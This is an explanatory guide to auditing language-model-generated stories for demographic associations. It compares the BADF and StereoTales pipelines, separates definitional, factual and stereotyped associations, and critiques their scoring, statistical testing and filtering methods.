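# Telling facts and definitions from stereotypes in audits of AI-generated text about demographic groups

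## What an association in a generated story can mean

A bias audit of a language model checks how the model's text describes people of different demographic groups. In one common design, the auditor asks the model for thousands of short stories. Each prompt specifies something about a character, such as religion or age, and the auditor counts the jobs, habits, feelings and circumstances that the model adds. A concept that appears more often in stories about one group than in stories about others is an *association*. An audit can produce hundreds of associations, and much of the auditor's work is deciding what they mean.

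Published studies of AI-generated stories report associations such as woman with female, Buddhist with meditates, senior with retired, and Jewish with finance. The first two come from *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2026), which presents BADF, a method that extracts descriptive concepts from stories and compares them across genders, races and religions. The other two come from *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages and looked for links among 19 demographic attributes of the protagonist.

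The four call for quite different responses, but they would look alike in a table of results. Each would appear as a group, a concept, and a figure showing that the two occur together more often than expected by chance.

The auditor should delete "woman" and "female". Pan and colleagues do so, arguing that "female" applies only to people whom the gender category already identifies as female, so its presence in the stories is no evidence of what the model has learned.

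The association between "Buddhist" and "meditates" is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues keep it, and in their stories with two characters, all ten of the highest-scoring religious associations link Buddhists with meditation, mindfulness or some form of spiritual peace. Auditors should keep it too, because a Buddhist need not meditate and plenty of other people do. Still, calling it a prejudice seems wrong. Auditors should ask how far the model overdoes the association, since its Buddhist characters meditate in stories set at sports venues, workplaces and places of education.

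An auditor can check the association between "senior" and "retired" against employment figures for people over 65. Le Jeune and colleagues used it in their instructions to human raters as an example of a generally benign association, and few people would disagree. The association between "Jewish" and "finance" belongs in the audit's findings because it repeats an old antisemitic theme. Nine of the 23 models produced it. When raters were asked whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype, their median answer was 4 on a five-point agreement scale, and a majority did not think the association was frequent in the real world.

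### The kinds of association

A *definitional association* follows from the meaning of the group's name, so anyone who knows what the name means can recognise the association without observing any members of the group.

A *constitutive practice* is something a group typically does as that group, though not every member does it. Meditation is part of Buddhism, but drinking tea would not be, even if a survey found that Buddhists drink more tea than their neighbours.

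A *factual association* matches a measured difference between groups in a stated population. The population matters because an association between "senior" and "retired" may match the figures for a country with a state pension at 65 but not for one where most people farm for as long as they are able.

A *stereotype* is a generalised belief about a group applied to its members. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be false, which affects what an audit counts.

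*Model-inferred bias*, a term that Pan and colleagues use, covers any association that comes from the model's learned patterns and not from the meaning of the group's name. It includes every association left on the list after the definitional ones are removed, such as "Buddhist" with "meditates" and, by the same rule, "senior" with "retired". "Bias" here refers only to where an association came from, so applying the term is not yet a criticism of the association.

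The labels overlap, so an auditor who tries to give each item exactly one label will soon find items that fit more than one. An association can be both model-inferred and factual, and on some accounts of stereotypes it can also be a stereotype.

### Four separate questions

Placing associations on a single scale, from harmless definitions through facts to harmful stereotypes, conflates four questions. The first is whether the association is true by the meaning of the words, which can be answered by reflecting on that meaning. The second is how often the combination occurs in the world, which requires population statistics. The third is how often it occurs in the model's text, which requires a count of stories. The fourth is whether it does harm, which people have to judge. An association that is true by meaning is also true of every member of the group in the world, but otherwise answering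 one question doesn't settle the others.

Le Jeune and colleagues collected ratings that show how much judgements of an association's harm and realism can differ. Their panel was 247 people living in the United Kingdom, and about eight of them rated each association. Each rater gave a *harm judgement*, an opinion on whether the association reinforces a harmful stereotype, and a *realism judgement*, an opinion on whether it is frequent in real-world data. The instructions warned that these were separate dimensions.

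| Association (trait in the prompt → trait in the story) | Models producing it | Mean harm rating, 1 to 5 | Frequent in the world, in the majority's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| child → student | 23 of 23 | 1.12 | yes |
| low income → basic education | 23 of 23 | 3.86 | yes |
| student → social services as a field of work | 10 of 23 | 1.57 | no |
| Jewish → business, finance and law | 9 of 23 | 3.86 | no |

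Every model linked children with being students and low income with basic education, but the panel gave these two associations very different harm ratings. The link between low income and basic education received the same mean harm rating as the link between Jewish people and finance, although the raters thought only the first was common in real life. They also rated one association as both unrealistic and nearly harmless. The highest harm rating, 4.62, went to a link between agricultural work and illiteracy, a pattern most raters believed was real.

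The realism judgements in the last column are opinions, and British raters may know little about literacy among the world's farm workers, so the column is only a proxy for actual statistics. With eight raters per item, a difference of a few tenths on the harm scale means little, but the gap between 1.12 and 3.86 is large enough to be meaningful.

How often a model links a group with a trait also depends on which of the two the prompt fixes. When the prompt made the character Jewish, nine models over-produced careers in business, finance and law. When the prompt fixed the career instead, twelve models over-produced Jewish characters. (The main text of *StereoTales* gives twelve for the first direction, but its detailed list of associations gives nine.) The same distinction applies to real populations. The share of Jewish people who work in finance is a different quantity from the share of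 finance workers who are Jewish, and in a country with a small Jewish population the second will be small however large the first is.

### Why "Buddhists meditate" sounds true

Most people would accept the sentence "Buddhists meditate", and meeting a Buddhist who has never meditated would not change their minds. Linguists call such sentences *generics*, which attribute a property to a kind without specifying how many members have it. *Generic Generalizations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that "most ravens are black" answers the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" does not. Generics differ in the exceptions they allow. "Dogs are mammals" seems to require that all dogs be mammals, whereas "a tiger is striped" can be true even if the occasional tiger has no stripes.

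The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has sorted generics by how the property relates to the kind, in a scheme set out in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024). *Quasi-definitional* generics attribute something that every member has. *Majority* generics are acceptable because most members have the property. Other generics attribute a characteristic property that only a minority has, such as "ducks lay eggs", which is true only of females. *Striking-property* generics attribute something dangerous or appalling, and people accept them on very little evidence. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Pit bulls attack children". The same paper gives "Canadians are right-handed" as a false generic, although most Canadians are right-handed. A majority is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a generic to be acceptable.

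*Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2006) reported six experiments on how people connect a type of thing with its properties. People draw a *principled connection* between dogs and having four legs, but not between dogs and being brown, even though brown dogs are common. *Representation of Principled Connections* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2009) distinguishes principled connections from logical, statistical and causal ones, and adds that a principled connection justifies expecting members of the type to generally have the property. The difference shows in explanations, where "it has four legs because it is a dog" makes sense but "it is brown because it is a dog" does not.

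"She meditates because she is a Buddhist" makes sense in the same way. Applying the idea to religions as well as dogs is a further step, but it seems reasonable. It places constitutive practices between definitions and correlations, since meditation is tied to Buddhism less strictly than a definition would require but more closely than a correlation would. This explains why the sentence sounds true even though not every Buddhist meditates.

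An auditor should not rely too heavily on this test, because it shows how speakers think about a kind, and speakers can be wrong. A person who believes the stereotype will find "he went into banking because he is Jewish" just as explanatory as the sentence about the Buddhist. The problem is worse with striking-property generics because, as Leslie has noted, news of a single terrorist act by a Muslim may be enough for some people to accept a generic about Muslims at large. So the feeling that an association "sounds right" is least reliable where stereotypes are strongest. A sounder check for a constitutive practice is to look at what the group itself teaches or asks of its members. This check distinguishes meditation, which Buddhist traditions teach, from banking, which Judaism does not.

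An audit entry such as "Buddhist, meditates" records only a comparison between sets of generated text, though it looks like a generic statement about Buddhists. Pan and colleagues warn that readers may mistake such entries for true characteristics of the groups, and ask readers to treat them as patterns within the models.

### Two accounts of "stereotype"

*Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) defines stereotypes as "false or misleading generalizations about groups" that people hold in a way that largely shields them from counterevidence. On this account, a generalization must be false to be a stereotype. An obvious objection is that many stereotypes contain a kernel of truth. Blum's answer is useful to auditors because it addresses the inference that would excuse an association between "Jewish" and "finance" in a generated story.

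Blum rejects the idea that the kernel of truth in "Jews are cheap" is that some Jews are cheap, because some members of every ethnic group are cheap and the stereotype was supposed to pick out something distinctive. "Some are" is also compatible with "most are not", so it can hardly be the true core of the generalisation. A better candidate is the comparative claim that the trait is more common in this group than in others. Blum accepts that such comparisons are often sound and wants to protect them, because societies detect injustice through figures on income, health or schooling. But even a correct comparison falls well short of the stereotype, which implies that nearly everyone in the group has the trait. Jewish people could be wealthy at a higher rate than Christians, for example, without a large percentage of them being wealthy.

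In *What is a Stereotype?*, Beeghly (2015) defends a descriptive view, on which stereotypes are not by definition false, unjustified or wrong. The main objection is that this view leaves out the common-sense idea that stereotyping is always objectionable. Beeghly counts this as an advantage, because we should investigate whether stereotyping is always wrong rather than assume it in the definition. Beeghly thinks the hypotheses that would make it always wrong are very likely false.

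The philosopher Katherine Puddifoot defines stereotypes in a similarly neutral way. Trakas (2025) reports in *Introduction to the book symposium* that she counts as a stereotype any attitude that ties a trait more closely to one social group than to another. Several commentators in the symposium object that this definition neglects the normative force of stereotypes. Their objection is partly relevant to audits, because Puddifoot's wording is very close to the definition of an association in an audit. If her definition were applied to generated text instead of people's attitudes, nearly every association in the results would count as a stereotype, including the one between "senior" and "retired."

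Research on language models has not settled on either account. *Adaptive Prompting* (Spliethöver, Knebler and colleagues, 2025) quotes wording from the benchmark StereoSet that describes "overgeneralized" beliefs, which is close to Blum's account. Le Jeune and colleagues gave their raters a definition that does not mention truth: a harmful stereotype is a widely held belief that could contribute to prejudice, discrimination or unfair treatment.

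The neutral account, on which a stereotype may be false, exaggerated or statistically accurate, is more practical for an audit than Blum's. On Blum's account, nobody could call something a stereotype before settling the facts about the world, and the questions about frequency and harm would again be treated as one. Blum might not object very strongly, having said that the neutral definitions are not flatly false and that the narrower one makes it easier to tell warranted generalisations from unwarranted ones. On the neutral account, however, calling something a stereotype is no longer a criticism. The auditor has to make any criticism separately, and whether an accurate stereotype deserves criticism is itself disputed.

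Blum also distinguishes *cultural* stereotypes, which people in a society widely recognise, from private ones formed by an individual, like Blum's imaginary Jim, who decides after a few bad experiences that Finnish-Americans are dishonest. A model's associations may be of either sort. The association between Jewish characters and finance is plainly cultural. Pan and colleagues also found a link between Black characters and entrepreneurship, which they describe as going beyond commonly anticipated stereotypes. An auditor who checks results only against a list of familiar stereotypes would miss this link.

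### Two errors and what they cost

An auditor who reports definitions as bias makes the harmful associations harder to find. In the StereoTales data, each model produced around 200 benign associations and between 20 and 45 harmful ones, so the harmful ones are already a minority without entries like "woman, female" on the list. Such entries also make the report less credible, because a developer who reads that the model associates women with being female will question the other findings. Worse, the developer might act on the entry and train the model to avoid plain description.

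The opposite error is to excuse a stereotype as fact. For example, an auditor might notice that Jewish people earn more than average in some country, decide that the association between "Jewish" and "finance" only reflects reality, and remove it from the list. This harms the people the stories describe, because the model keeps producing the association and the audit has in effect certified it as true.

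Wrongly removing a stereotype early is harder to fix than wrongly keeping a definition, because later checks will probably catch the definition but won't cover what was removed. This is a reason to set a high bar for removal in the early steps. Pan and colleagues remove a concept only if it could never apply to another group, which is why the association between "Buddhist" and "meditates" is still on their list.

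### Why one story is not enough

None of these patterns can be seen in a single story. A Jewish accountant is as legitimate a character as any other. Careful readers also disagree about individual texts. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained annotators independently judged whether each of 50 news articles contained stereotyping. Their agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. News differs from fiction, but there is little reason to expect fiction to be easier to judge.

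Le Jeune and colleagues observe that some biases surface only across hundreds of generations, so finding them requires counting as well as reading. The differences can be even smaller than that suggests. For the concepts that Pan and colleagues retained for Buddhists in their two-character stories, the average gap between Buddhist characters and the religious group with the fewest mentions was 0.35 percentage points, or about one extra appearance in every 290 stories.

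## From stories to a list of candidate associations

To find gaps of a third of a percentage point, auditors have to generate stories under controlled conditions, reduce each story to items that a program can count, and set a rule for which differences to list. Poor choices at any step fill the list with entries that reveal little about how the model portrays a group. Pan et al. and Le Jeune et al. chose differently at almost every step, so their pipelines are useful to compare in detail.

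### How BADF turns stories into concepts

Pan and colleagues generated their stories with three small open models, two from Meta's Llama 3.2 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They prompted the models for stories of at most ten sentences, each set at a particular location and featuring either one character or two from different groups, such as a Buddhist and a Christian. The 87 locations fall into ten categories, such as healthcare, sports and law, and include a blood bank, a golf course and a prison.

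The prompts convey gender through first names alone, such as Emily and John. For race and religion they add a label to the name, as in "Lily, a Buddhist" or "Lamar, black race". For the two-character version, the researchers collected 10,440 stories about religion, the same number about race, and 8,700 about gender.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then listed the defining characteristics of each character. Its instructions excluded one-off actions and anything the story did not support. In further passes, the model checked its list against the story and split compound phrases, such as "confident public speaker" into "confident" and "public speaker". It also generalised phrases that were too specific to recur, changing "plays with John after class" to "plays with friends after class", for example.

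Even then, one idea may have several wordings, which a program would count as separate concepts. To find them, the researchers used a sentence-embedding model, which converts each phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. They merged phrases whose similarity was above 0.63, on a scale where identical phrases score 1. For example, "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter" became one concept, and the program picked one of the two wordings at random as its label.

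A lower threshold would merge different ideas, and a higher one would leave more synonyms separate. When the researchers checked 50 stories by hand, they found no merged group that mixed different ideas, but some synonyms had stayed separate. In the published results, for example, "practices mindfulness", "practices mindfulness at work" and "explores mindfulness" are three separate entries among the strongest associations for Buddhists, and "nervous" and "anxious" are separate throughout. Leaving synonyms separate makes one tendency look like several, and it can hide a tendency if no single wording is frequent enough to pass the statistical test.

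In the same check, about 93% of the extracted concepts were correct, and the extractor found about 98% of those it should have found. Some errors probably come from attaching a concept to the wrong character. For example, one of the ten strongest associations for Buddhist characters is "collaborates with a Buddhist", which seems to describe the other person in the story.

A 7% error rate distorts the comparison only if the errors fall unequally across groups, which they may. The extractor receives the character's label along with the story, and if it has learned to associate Buddhists with serenity, it may record a calm Buddhist as "mindful" and a calm Christian as "calm". The association would then come from the extractor, not the model under audit. Pan and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for all groups, which cannot reveal this problem. An auditor can reduce the risk by replacing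 names and labels with neutral placeholders before extraction, although other words in some stories will still reveal the group.

### The distinctiveness score

Each character in each story now has a list of concepts. Within each location category, Pan and colleagues count how many of a group's lists contain a given concept. They subtract the count for whichever *other* group has the fewest, and divide by the group's total number of lists:

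score = (count for this group − lowest count among the other groups) ÷ number of lists for this group

A negative result becomes zero. The concept becomes a candidate association for the group if the score is above zero and a chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.05. The test compares the counts in all the groups with those expected if the group made no difference. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the observed one. An exclusivity filter then removes concepts that could apply to only one group.

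Pan and colleagues calculate the score by subtracting the lowest count among the other groups, so a group can score high by being well ahead of only the lowest group. They describe a high score as a sign that the concept appears much more often with this group than with any other, but that would be true only if they subtracted the highest count among the other groups. The constructed figures below show the effect for the concept "nervous" in four groups with 1,000 lists each.

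| Group | Lists containing "nervous" | BADF score | Difference from the other three groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.040 | +0.5 percentage points |
| B | 55 | 0.035 | −0.2 percentage points |
| C | 20 | 0 | −4.8 percentage points |
| D | 90 | 0.070 | +4.5 percentage points |

Groups A, B and D all have scores above zero. The chi-squared test gives one p-value for the whole concept, which here is far below 0.05, so it does not distinguish between these groups. "Nervous" therefore goes on the list for three of the four groups, including group B, even though its characters are nervous slightly less often than everyone else's.

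The published results have this pattern. In two-character stories set in healthcare, "nervous" appears twice among the ten strongest racial associations, for White and for Asian characters. When the prompts called for negative experiences, "devout" became a leading healthcare association for Christian, Jewish and Muslim characters. The simplest explanation is that the model seldom calls Buddhists devout, but the list has no entry for that. The gender results don't have this problem because, with only two groups, there is only one other count to compare against.

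Subtracting the highest count instead would be too strict. If groups A and D both had 90 nervous characters, both would score zero, although both would be well above B and C. It is better to compare each group with all the others combined, as in the last column of the table, and to run a separate test for each group. With the table's figures, "nervous" would be unusually common for D and unusually rare for C, and A and B would drop out. Rarity matters too, because if a model hardly ever makes one group's characters confident, or doctors, that is as much a part of its portrayal as the traits it adds. Neither BADF nor StereoTales lists unusually rare associations.

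The formula subtracts raw counts, which works for BADF because its groups are the same size by design. Auditors who apply it to groups of different sizes can get misleading scores. If one group has 2,000 lists and another has 1,000, counts of 100 and 60 would give the first group a positive score, even though the concept appears in only 5% of its lists and in 6% of the other group's. Converting each count to a rate before subtracting avoids this error.

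Because each location category is scored separately, the same association can appear on the list several times. Five of the ten strongest religious associations in the two-character stories are "meditates" for Buddhists, each in a different location category. These repeats help show how widely an association holds across locations, but they make the list's length a poor measure of how many different associations the model has.

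### Thousands of tests

Suppose an auditor tests 4,000 concepts from a model that treats every group alike. About 5% of the tests will still give a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so the auditor will have about 200 false findings.

BADF's scoring rule would produce even more false entries, because each of the 200 concepts would get a positive score for every group above the lowest. With four groups, the list could contain up to 600 false entries. Pan and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.05 and describe no correction for the number of tests, even though they extract concepts freely and test them separately in ten location categories.

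Their published average p-values give some idea of how much this matters. If there were no real differences, p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those below 0.05 would average about 0.025. For the single-character stories about gender, the average p-value on the final list is 0.020 for women and 0.024 for men, so the list for men looks much as it would if chance had produced most of it. For religion the averages are around 0.010, which suggests many more real differences. These averages are only a rough guide, because a list can mix a few strong associations with many weak ones, and chi-squared p-values are unreliable for concepts that appear in only a handful of stories.

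The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is a common way to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those the auditor keeps. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 times its position, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and keeps that finding and all those before it. With 4,000 tests, an auditor can keep 100 findings only if the hundredth p-value is at most 0.00125.

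An auditor can also estimate the number of false findings by shuffling the group labels among the stories and rerunning the whole analysis. Any association that appears after shuffling is due to chance. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how many associations the pipeline lists when none are real, including any that the scoring rule adds. For stories with two characters, the auditor should swap labels only within each story, because the two characters' traits depend on each other.

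Running fewer tests also helps. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a daughter or a son under otherwise matching prompts. It used fixed word lists for twelve categories and reported rate ratios with confidence intervals and corrected p-values. But fixed lists can measure some categories poorly. In a check on 50 pairs of stories, the word counts matched human readers' judgements fairly well for warmth (a correlation of 0.67) but poorly for agency (0.25).

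### How StereoTales fills in a form for each character

Le Jeune and colleagues decided in advance to record 19 attributes, such as religion, income level and housing status, with 79 possible values in total. Each prompt gives the main character one of these values and uses one of 36 scenarios, which include playing chess, applying for food stamps and robbing a grocery store. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand into the other nine languages, including French, Dutch, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

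Each model wrote one story for every combination of value and scenario in each language, for a total of 2,844 stories per language. For any one value, such as "Hindu", that is only 36 stories per language, or 360 across all languages.

Three small commercial models then read each story and filled in the character's attributes from the closed list. They were supposed to answer "unknown" if the story gave no clear evidence. The pipeline took the majority answer and recorded "unknown" when the models disagreed. When checked against human annotations of 30 English and French stories, the models matched the humans on 87% of the entries. They answered "unknown" where the humans gave a value on 9%, and gave a different value on 5%. Professional field was among the least accurate attributes, with a different value in four of the 30 stories. The association between Jewish characters and finance depends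 on this attribute, so an auditor would want a larger check of it that also covers the other eight languages.

The statistical analysis has two levels. At the first, Le Jeune and colleagues take a pair of attributes, such as age and employment status, and build a table of how often each combination of their values occurs. They run Fisher's exact test by simulation to check whether the second attribute depends on the first at all. This test is more reliable than the chi-squared test when counts are small. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the tests that start from the same attribute.

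A table must also show an effect of a certain size, because in a large sample even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The researchers measure the size with *Cramér's V*, which is 0 when two attributes are unrelated and 1 when the link between them is as strong as it can be. In its basic form,

V = √( χ² ÷ ( n × (k − 1) ) )

where χ² is the chi-squared statistic, n is the number of stories, and k is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. Le Jeune and colleagues use a version that corrects for small samples. They require V to reach 0.3 for a table with two rows or columns and lower values for larger tables, such as 0.15 for six ages by five employment statuses.

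The second level looks for the particular combinations responsible, such as "senior" with "retired". Each combination gets its own Fisher test, followed by the *Benjamini–Yekutieli correction*, which stays valid however the tests depend on one another. It is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg, by a factor of about four for a table with 30 cells. A combination that passes must also have a lift of at least 2. The researchers ran this analysis once on all languages together and once on each language, and found 1,580 different associations.

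These requirements produce a much more selective list than BADF's. In the made-up "nervous" example, Cramér's V is only about 0.11, so the whole table would fail at the first level and no group would be listed.

The drawback is that this method can miss real associations, especially when each language is analyzed separately. Suppose a trait appears in four of a model's 36 stories about Buddhists in one language and in seven of its 180 stories about the other five religious groups. The trait is more than twice as common in the stories about Buddhists as in all the stories combined, but the p-value is about 0.09 before any correction. An association that appears on the French list but not the Dutch one may have narrowly missed the threshold in Dutch. An auditor who wants to claim that two languages differ should test the difference directly.

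### What lift can and cannot show

*Lift* is how often an attribute appears with a group, divided by how often it appears overall:

lift = (share of the group's stories with the attribute) ÷ (share of all stories with the attribute)

A lift of 1 means the attribute is as common for the group as it is overall, and a lift of 2 means it is twice as common. In the "nervous" example, 9% of group D's lists contain the concept, compared with 5.6% of all lists, so the lift is 1.6.

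The more common an attribute is, the lower its maximum lift. If 60% of all protagonists are women, the lift of "woman" cannot exceed 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.67. A rule requiring a lift of at least 2 would therefore leave the association between healthcare workers and women off the list, even if the model made every healthcare worker a woman. The same rule excludes any attribute that appears in more than half of all stories.

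The rule favors rare attributes. An attribute that rises from 0.5% of all stories to 2% of a group's has a lift of 4, although 2% of 360 stories is only about seven. One that rises from 45% to 85% has a lift of 1.9 and misses the cut, although it changes the portrayal of far more characters. The significance test will remove some of the rare attributes but cannot bring back the common ones. Auditors should therefore report both percentages beside the lift and add a second rule that admits attributes with large differences in percentage points.

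Lift is also capped because the overall rate includes the group's own stories. If a group makes up half the stories, its lift cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if the attribute never appears in the other half. StereoTales has several attributes with only two values, such as urban and rural, and its prompts use both values equally often. The published list nevertheless links urban characters with being aged 30 to 44 in 21 of 23 models. By the stated formula, this would require those models to write almost no rural characters of that age, which is hard to believe.

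Le Jeune and colleagues do not explain the result. They may have calculated the overall share from all the stories, not only those whose prompts specified urban or rural. Adults of 30 to 44 could then be over-represented among both urban and rural characters because many other prompts ask for children or retired people. An audit should therefore state exactly which stories the overall figure includes.

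### Free concepts or a closed list

Free extraction lets BADF find associations that nobody thought to look for. It linked Buddhists with meditation, Black characters with entrepreneurship, and women with nervousness. StereoTales could not have found these associations, because none of its 19 attributes covers religious practices or feelings, and its closest professional category combines business with finance and law. A list of census categories will not help an auditor who wants to know how characters feel and behave.

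A closed list is better for most of the later steps in the audit. The auditor uses the same categories for every model and language, so the results are directly comparable. The auditor also has fewer tests to run and no synonyms to merge. Many of the categories have counterparts in official statistics, which don't cover associations such as White people being nervous in hospitals. The 1,580 associations between fixed categories are also few enough for people to rate.

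An auditor can also extract attributes without preset categories and group them afterwards. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,536 different attributes of the heroes in 5,531 bedtime stories and sorted them into five groups, such as physical and moral traits. It measured bias by correlating words with the family background or child's gender given in the prompt, and by testing how well a program could guess these from the story alone.

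It makes sense for a new audit to use free extraction on a first batch of stories, draw up a closed list of the most interesting concepts, and test that list on a second batch. The auditor can explore the first batch freely, because most chance findings will not recur in the second. If the auditor used the same stories for both steps, a concept that made the list by chance would also pass the test.

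### Associations that come from the prompt

A statistically sound comparison can still reflect the prompt more than the model's view of a group. The prompt "Write a story about Lily, a Buddhist, at a hospital" gives only one fact about Lily. A human writer would assume the fact matters and probably work Buddhism into the plot, and a model trained on human writing is likely to do the same. A resulting association between Buddhism and meditation shows what the model does when the prompt draws attention to religion, but not how often it would mention meditation if the character's religion were a minor detail.

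BADF's gender prompts do not have this problem, because they contain only names. This difference makes it risky to compare the categories. If religion produces stronger associations than gender, one reason may be that the prompts state the religion but only imply the gender through a name.

A control condition can show how much the label contributes. The auditor could add prompts such as "Lily, a gardener" and count how often Lily gardens or talks about plants at the hospital. If gardeners do this as often as Buddhists meditate, most of the effect comes from the model's tendency to use whatever the prompt mentions. If Buddhists meditate far more often than gardeners garden, or if Christians pray far less often than Buddhists meditate, the effect partly depends on the particular group.

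The wording of the labels may matter too. In BADF's prompts, Jack is "a Christian" and Henry is "a Muslim", but Sarah "believes in Judaism", which puts more weight on belief. Each religion also has only two names, one male and one female, so whatever the model associates with the name Lily will show up as an association with Buddhists. Using the same names for every religion would remove that problem, though some combinations of name and religion would be unusual.

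Putting two characters in a story creates further associations. More than half of the ten strongest associations for Jewish characters in the two-character stories concern interfaith dialogue or learning. Each of these stories pairs members of two different religions, so interfaith dialogue is an obvious plot. Such dialogue does not appear among the ten strongest religious associations in the single-character stories.

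The results for gender also change. When women appear alone, their leading trait is determination. When they appear beside a man, their leading traits are nervousness and anxiety, and the men's is supporting a friend. In a short story about two people, one often has a problem and the other helps. The model often gives the woman the problem, which is a real finding about how it casts a man and a woman together. But an auditor who had run only one version would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about how the model portrays women.

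Pan and colleagues also tried leaving the group out of the visible prompt. They took the model's internal representation of the original request and inserted it into a prompt for a story about a row of X's. Meditation disappeared from the top of the religious list, which had been filled with Buddhists when the same model was given ordinary two-character prompts. Nine of the ten strongest associations were now Christians being "devout", each in a different location category. Much of what an audit finds therefore depends on how the model is given the character's group.

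The StereoTales prompt affects its results differently, by instructing the model to reveal many details of the character's background. It suggests thirteen, including sexual orientation, political orientation, literacy and immigration status. This gives the extractors something to record, since most short stories would never mention a character's politics. But it also makes the model specify details it would normally leave open, so the audit measures what the model writes when told to include such details, rather than what it would include unprompted. The frequencies are therefore not reliable estimates for ordinary bedtime stories or marketing copy.

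The wording of other instructions matters too. When Le Jeune and colleagues told the models not to rely on stereotypes, the stories produced fewer associations, including fewer harmful ones. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" made almost no difference.

An audit can avoid specifying a group. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked 12 models to brainstorm "20 diverse user profiles" at a time and collected 120,000 profiles. They used a normalised Cramér's V to measure the link between each of four identity traits and each of four social traits, 16 pairs in all. This removes the emphasis on one group, although the word "diverse" and the requested fields, which include sexual orientation and social class, still influence which profiles the models generate.

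### Associations that come from the recording rules

The rules for extracting attributes from a story can create an association even when the attribute isn't mentioned in the story. In StereoTales, the extractors must record a character's parental status as "unknown" if it isn't mentioned, except in obvious cases, such as when the character is a child. Without any mention of parental status, a 40-year-old is therefore recorded as unknown and an eight-year-old as childless.

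The effect can be large. Suppose a model writes 36 stories about children, none of which mentions offspring, and 180 stories about older characters. Of the 180, 60 mention the character's children, 6 mention that the character has none, and 114 do neither. The link between "child" and "childless" has a lift of 5.1 if the table includes the unknown cases, and 2.4 if it leaves them out. Without the exception, the stories about children would provide no evidence for the link. In the published results, all 23 models have this association.

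The same mechanism can affect cases that are less obvious than the one about children. The extractors may record a character's health as good if the story doesn't mention it, and 20 of the 23 models associate renting a home with good health. Some of those renters may count as healthy only because their stories didn't mention health, while stories about homeless characters did.

Extractors can also distort the results by answering "unknown". Le Jeune and colleagues point out that if extractors regularly failed to record characters as cisgender, which stories rarely state, the lift of the remaining value would rise. They saw no such imbalance between values when they checked 30 stories, but those stories contain very few examples of most values.

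An auditor can track these effects by having the extractor quote the sentence that supports each value, and by marking every value that comes from a default rule. The auditor can then rerun the analysis without the marked values to see which associations depend on the stories and which on the default rule.

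## Removing what is true by definition

Some entries on a list of candidate associations only repeat the meaning of the group's name. An auditor needs to remove these, but can easily remove the wrong entries, because a concept can be closely tied to a group without being part of what its name means. BADF's exclusivity filter does not quite meet this need, because it removes concepts that could apply to only one group, whether or not they are part of the name's meaning.

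### What the exclusivity filter does

Pan and colleagues apply the filter after the statistical steps and use the extraction model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge. The input for each concept is a phrase, a group and a category, such as "meditates", "Buddhist" and "religions". It doesn't include the story, the counts or the other groups in the comparison.

A yes from the model removes the concept. The model must answer yes if the phrase is unique to the group, meaning that it "can never be applied to other identities", or if it is a "universal fact of the identity only", which also cannot apply to any other group. It must answer no if the phrase could apply to several groups, is too general, is a stereotype, or is an adjective that doesn't fully indicate exclusivity.

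The rule about stereotypes protects the audit's main findings. Some traits appear in human writing mostly in connection with one group, so a model trained on that writing could wrongly treat them as exclusive to the group. The rule about adjectives covers words such as "nervous" and "determined", which can describe anyone, no matter how often the stories use them for women.

However, the stereotype rule only works if the judge recognises the stereotype, which is hard to do from a short phrase. "Nursing" could mean a profession open to everyone or breastfeeding a baby, and the judge doesn't see the sentence in the story that the word came from. An auditor can fix this by including that sentence.

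Pan and colleagues ran the judge, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off and some randomness in its answers (a temperature of 0.7), so a borderline concept might be kept on one run and removed on the next. Asking the judge several times and removing only the concepts that get a yes every time would make the filter more cautious. The filter's reported accuracy of 98% doesn't address the larger problem, because the human labels used to measure it also recorded whether a concept was exclusive, not whether it was definitional.

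### Exclusive and definitional are different properties

For a group G and a concept C, the two properties are:

- C is *definitional* for G if everyone in G must have C, so "a G who is not C" is impossible.
- C is *exclusive* to G if everyone with C must be in G, so "a C who is not a G" is impossible.

The inference can go from the group to the concept or from the concept to the group. Both inferences hold only when the concept and the group cover exactly the same people, as with "female" and the group that BADF labels "Female".

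"Monotheist" describes Muslims by definition, since belief in one God is part of what being a Muslim ordinarily means. But the word also applies to Jews and Christians, so the exclusivity filter would probably keep it. The audit would then list part of the definition of Islam as model-inferred bias.

Conversely, the filter would probably remove "had a bar mitzvah" because the ceremony is specific to Judaism, even though many Jewish people never had one. Meditating isn't part of the definition of a Buddhist either, but the filter keeps "meditates" because people of other religions meditate too. If a model gave nearly every Muslim woman a hijab, the filter might remove that concept too, and the audit would miss a very uniform portrayal.

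BADF's own results contain another example, the word "devout". It appears in the lists for Christian, Jewish and Muslim characters, and the filter is right to keep it because a Christian need not be devout. But the fact that it passed the filter is not evidence that it is unrelated to religion as such.

The most serious errors concern tropes that people tell about only one group, such as "secretly controls the banks", an old accusation against Jewish people. The phrase could logically apply to anyone, and the stereotype rule should also prevent its removal. But a judge whose examples of the accusation are almost all about Jewish people may treat it as unique to them and answer yes. The audit would then delete an antisemitic trope as if it were part of the meaning of "Jewish".

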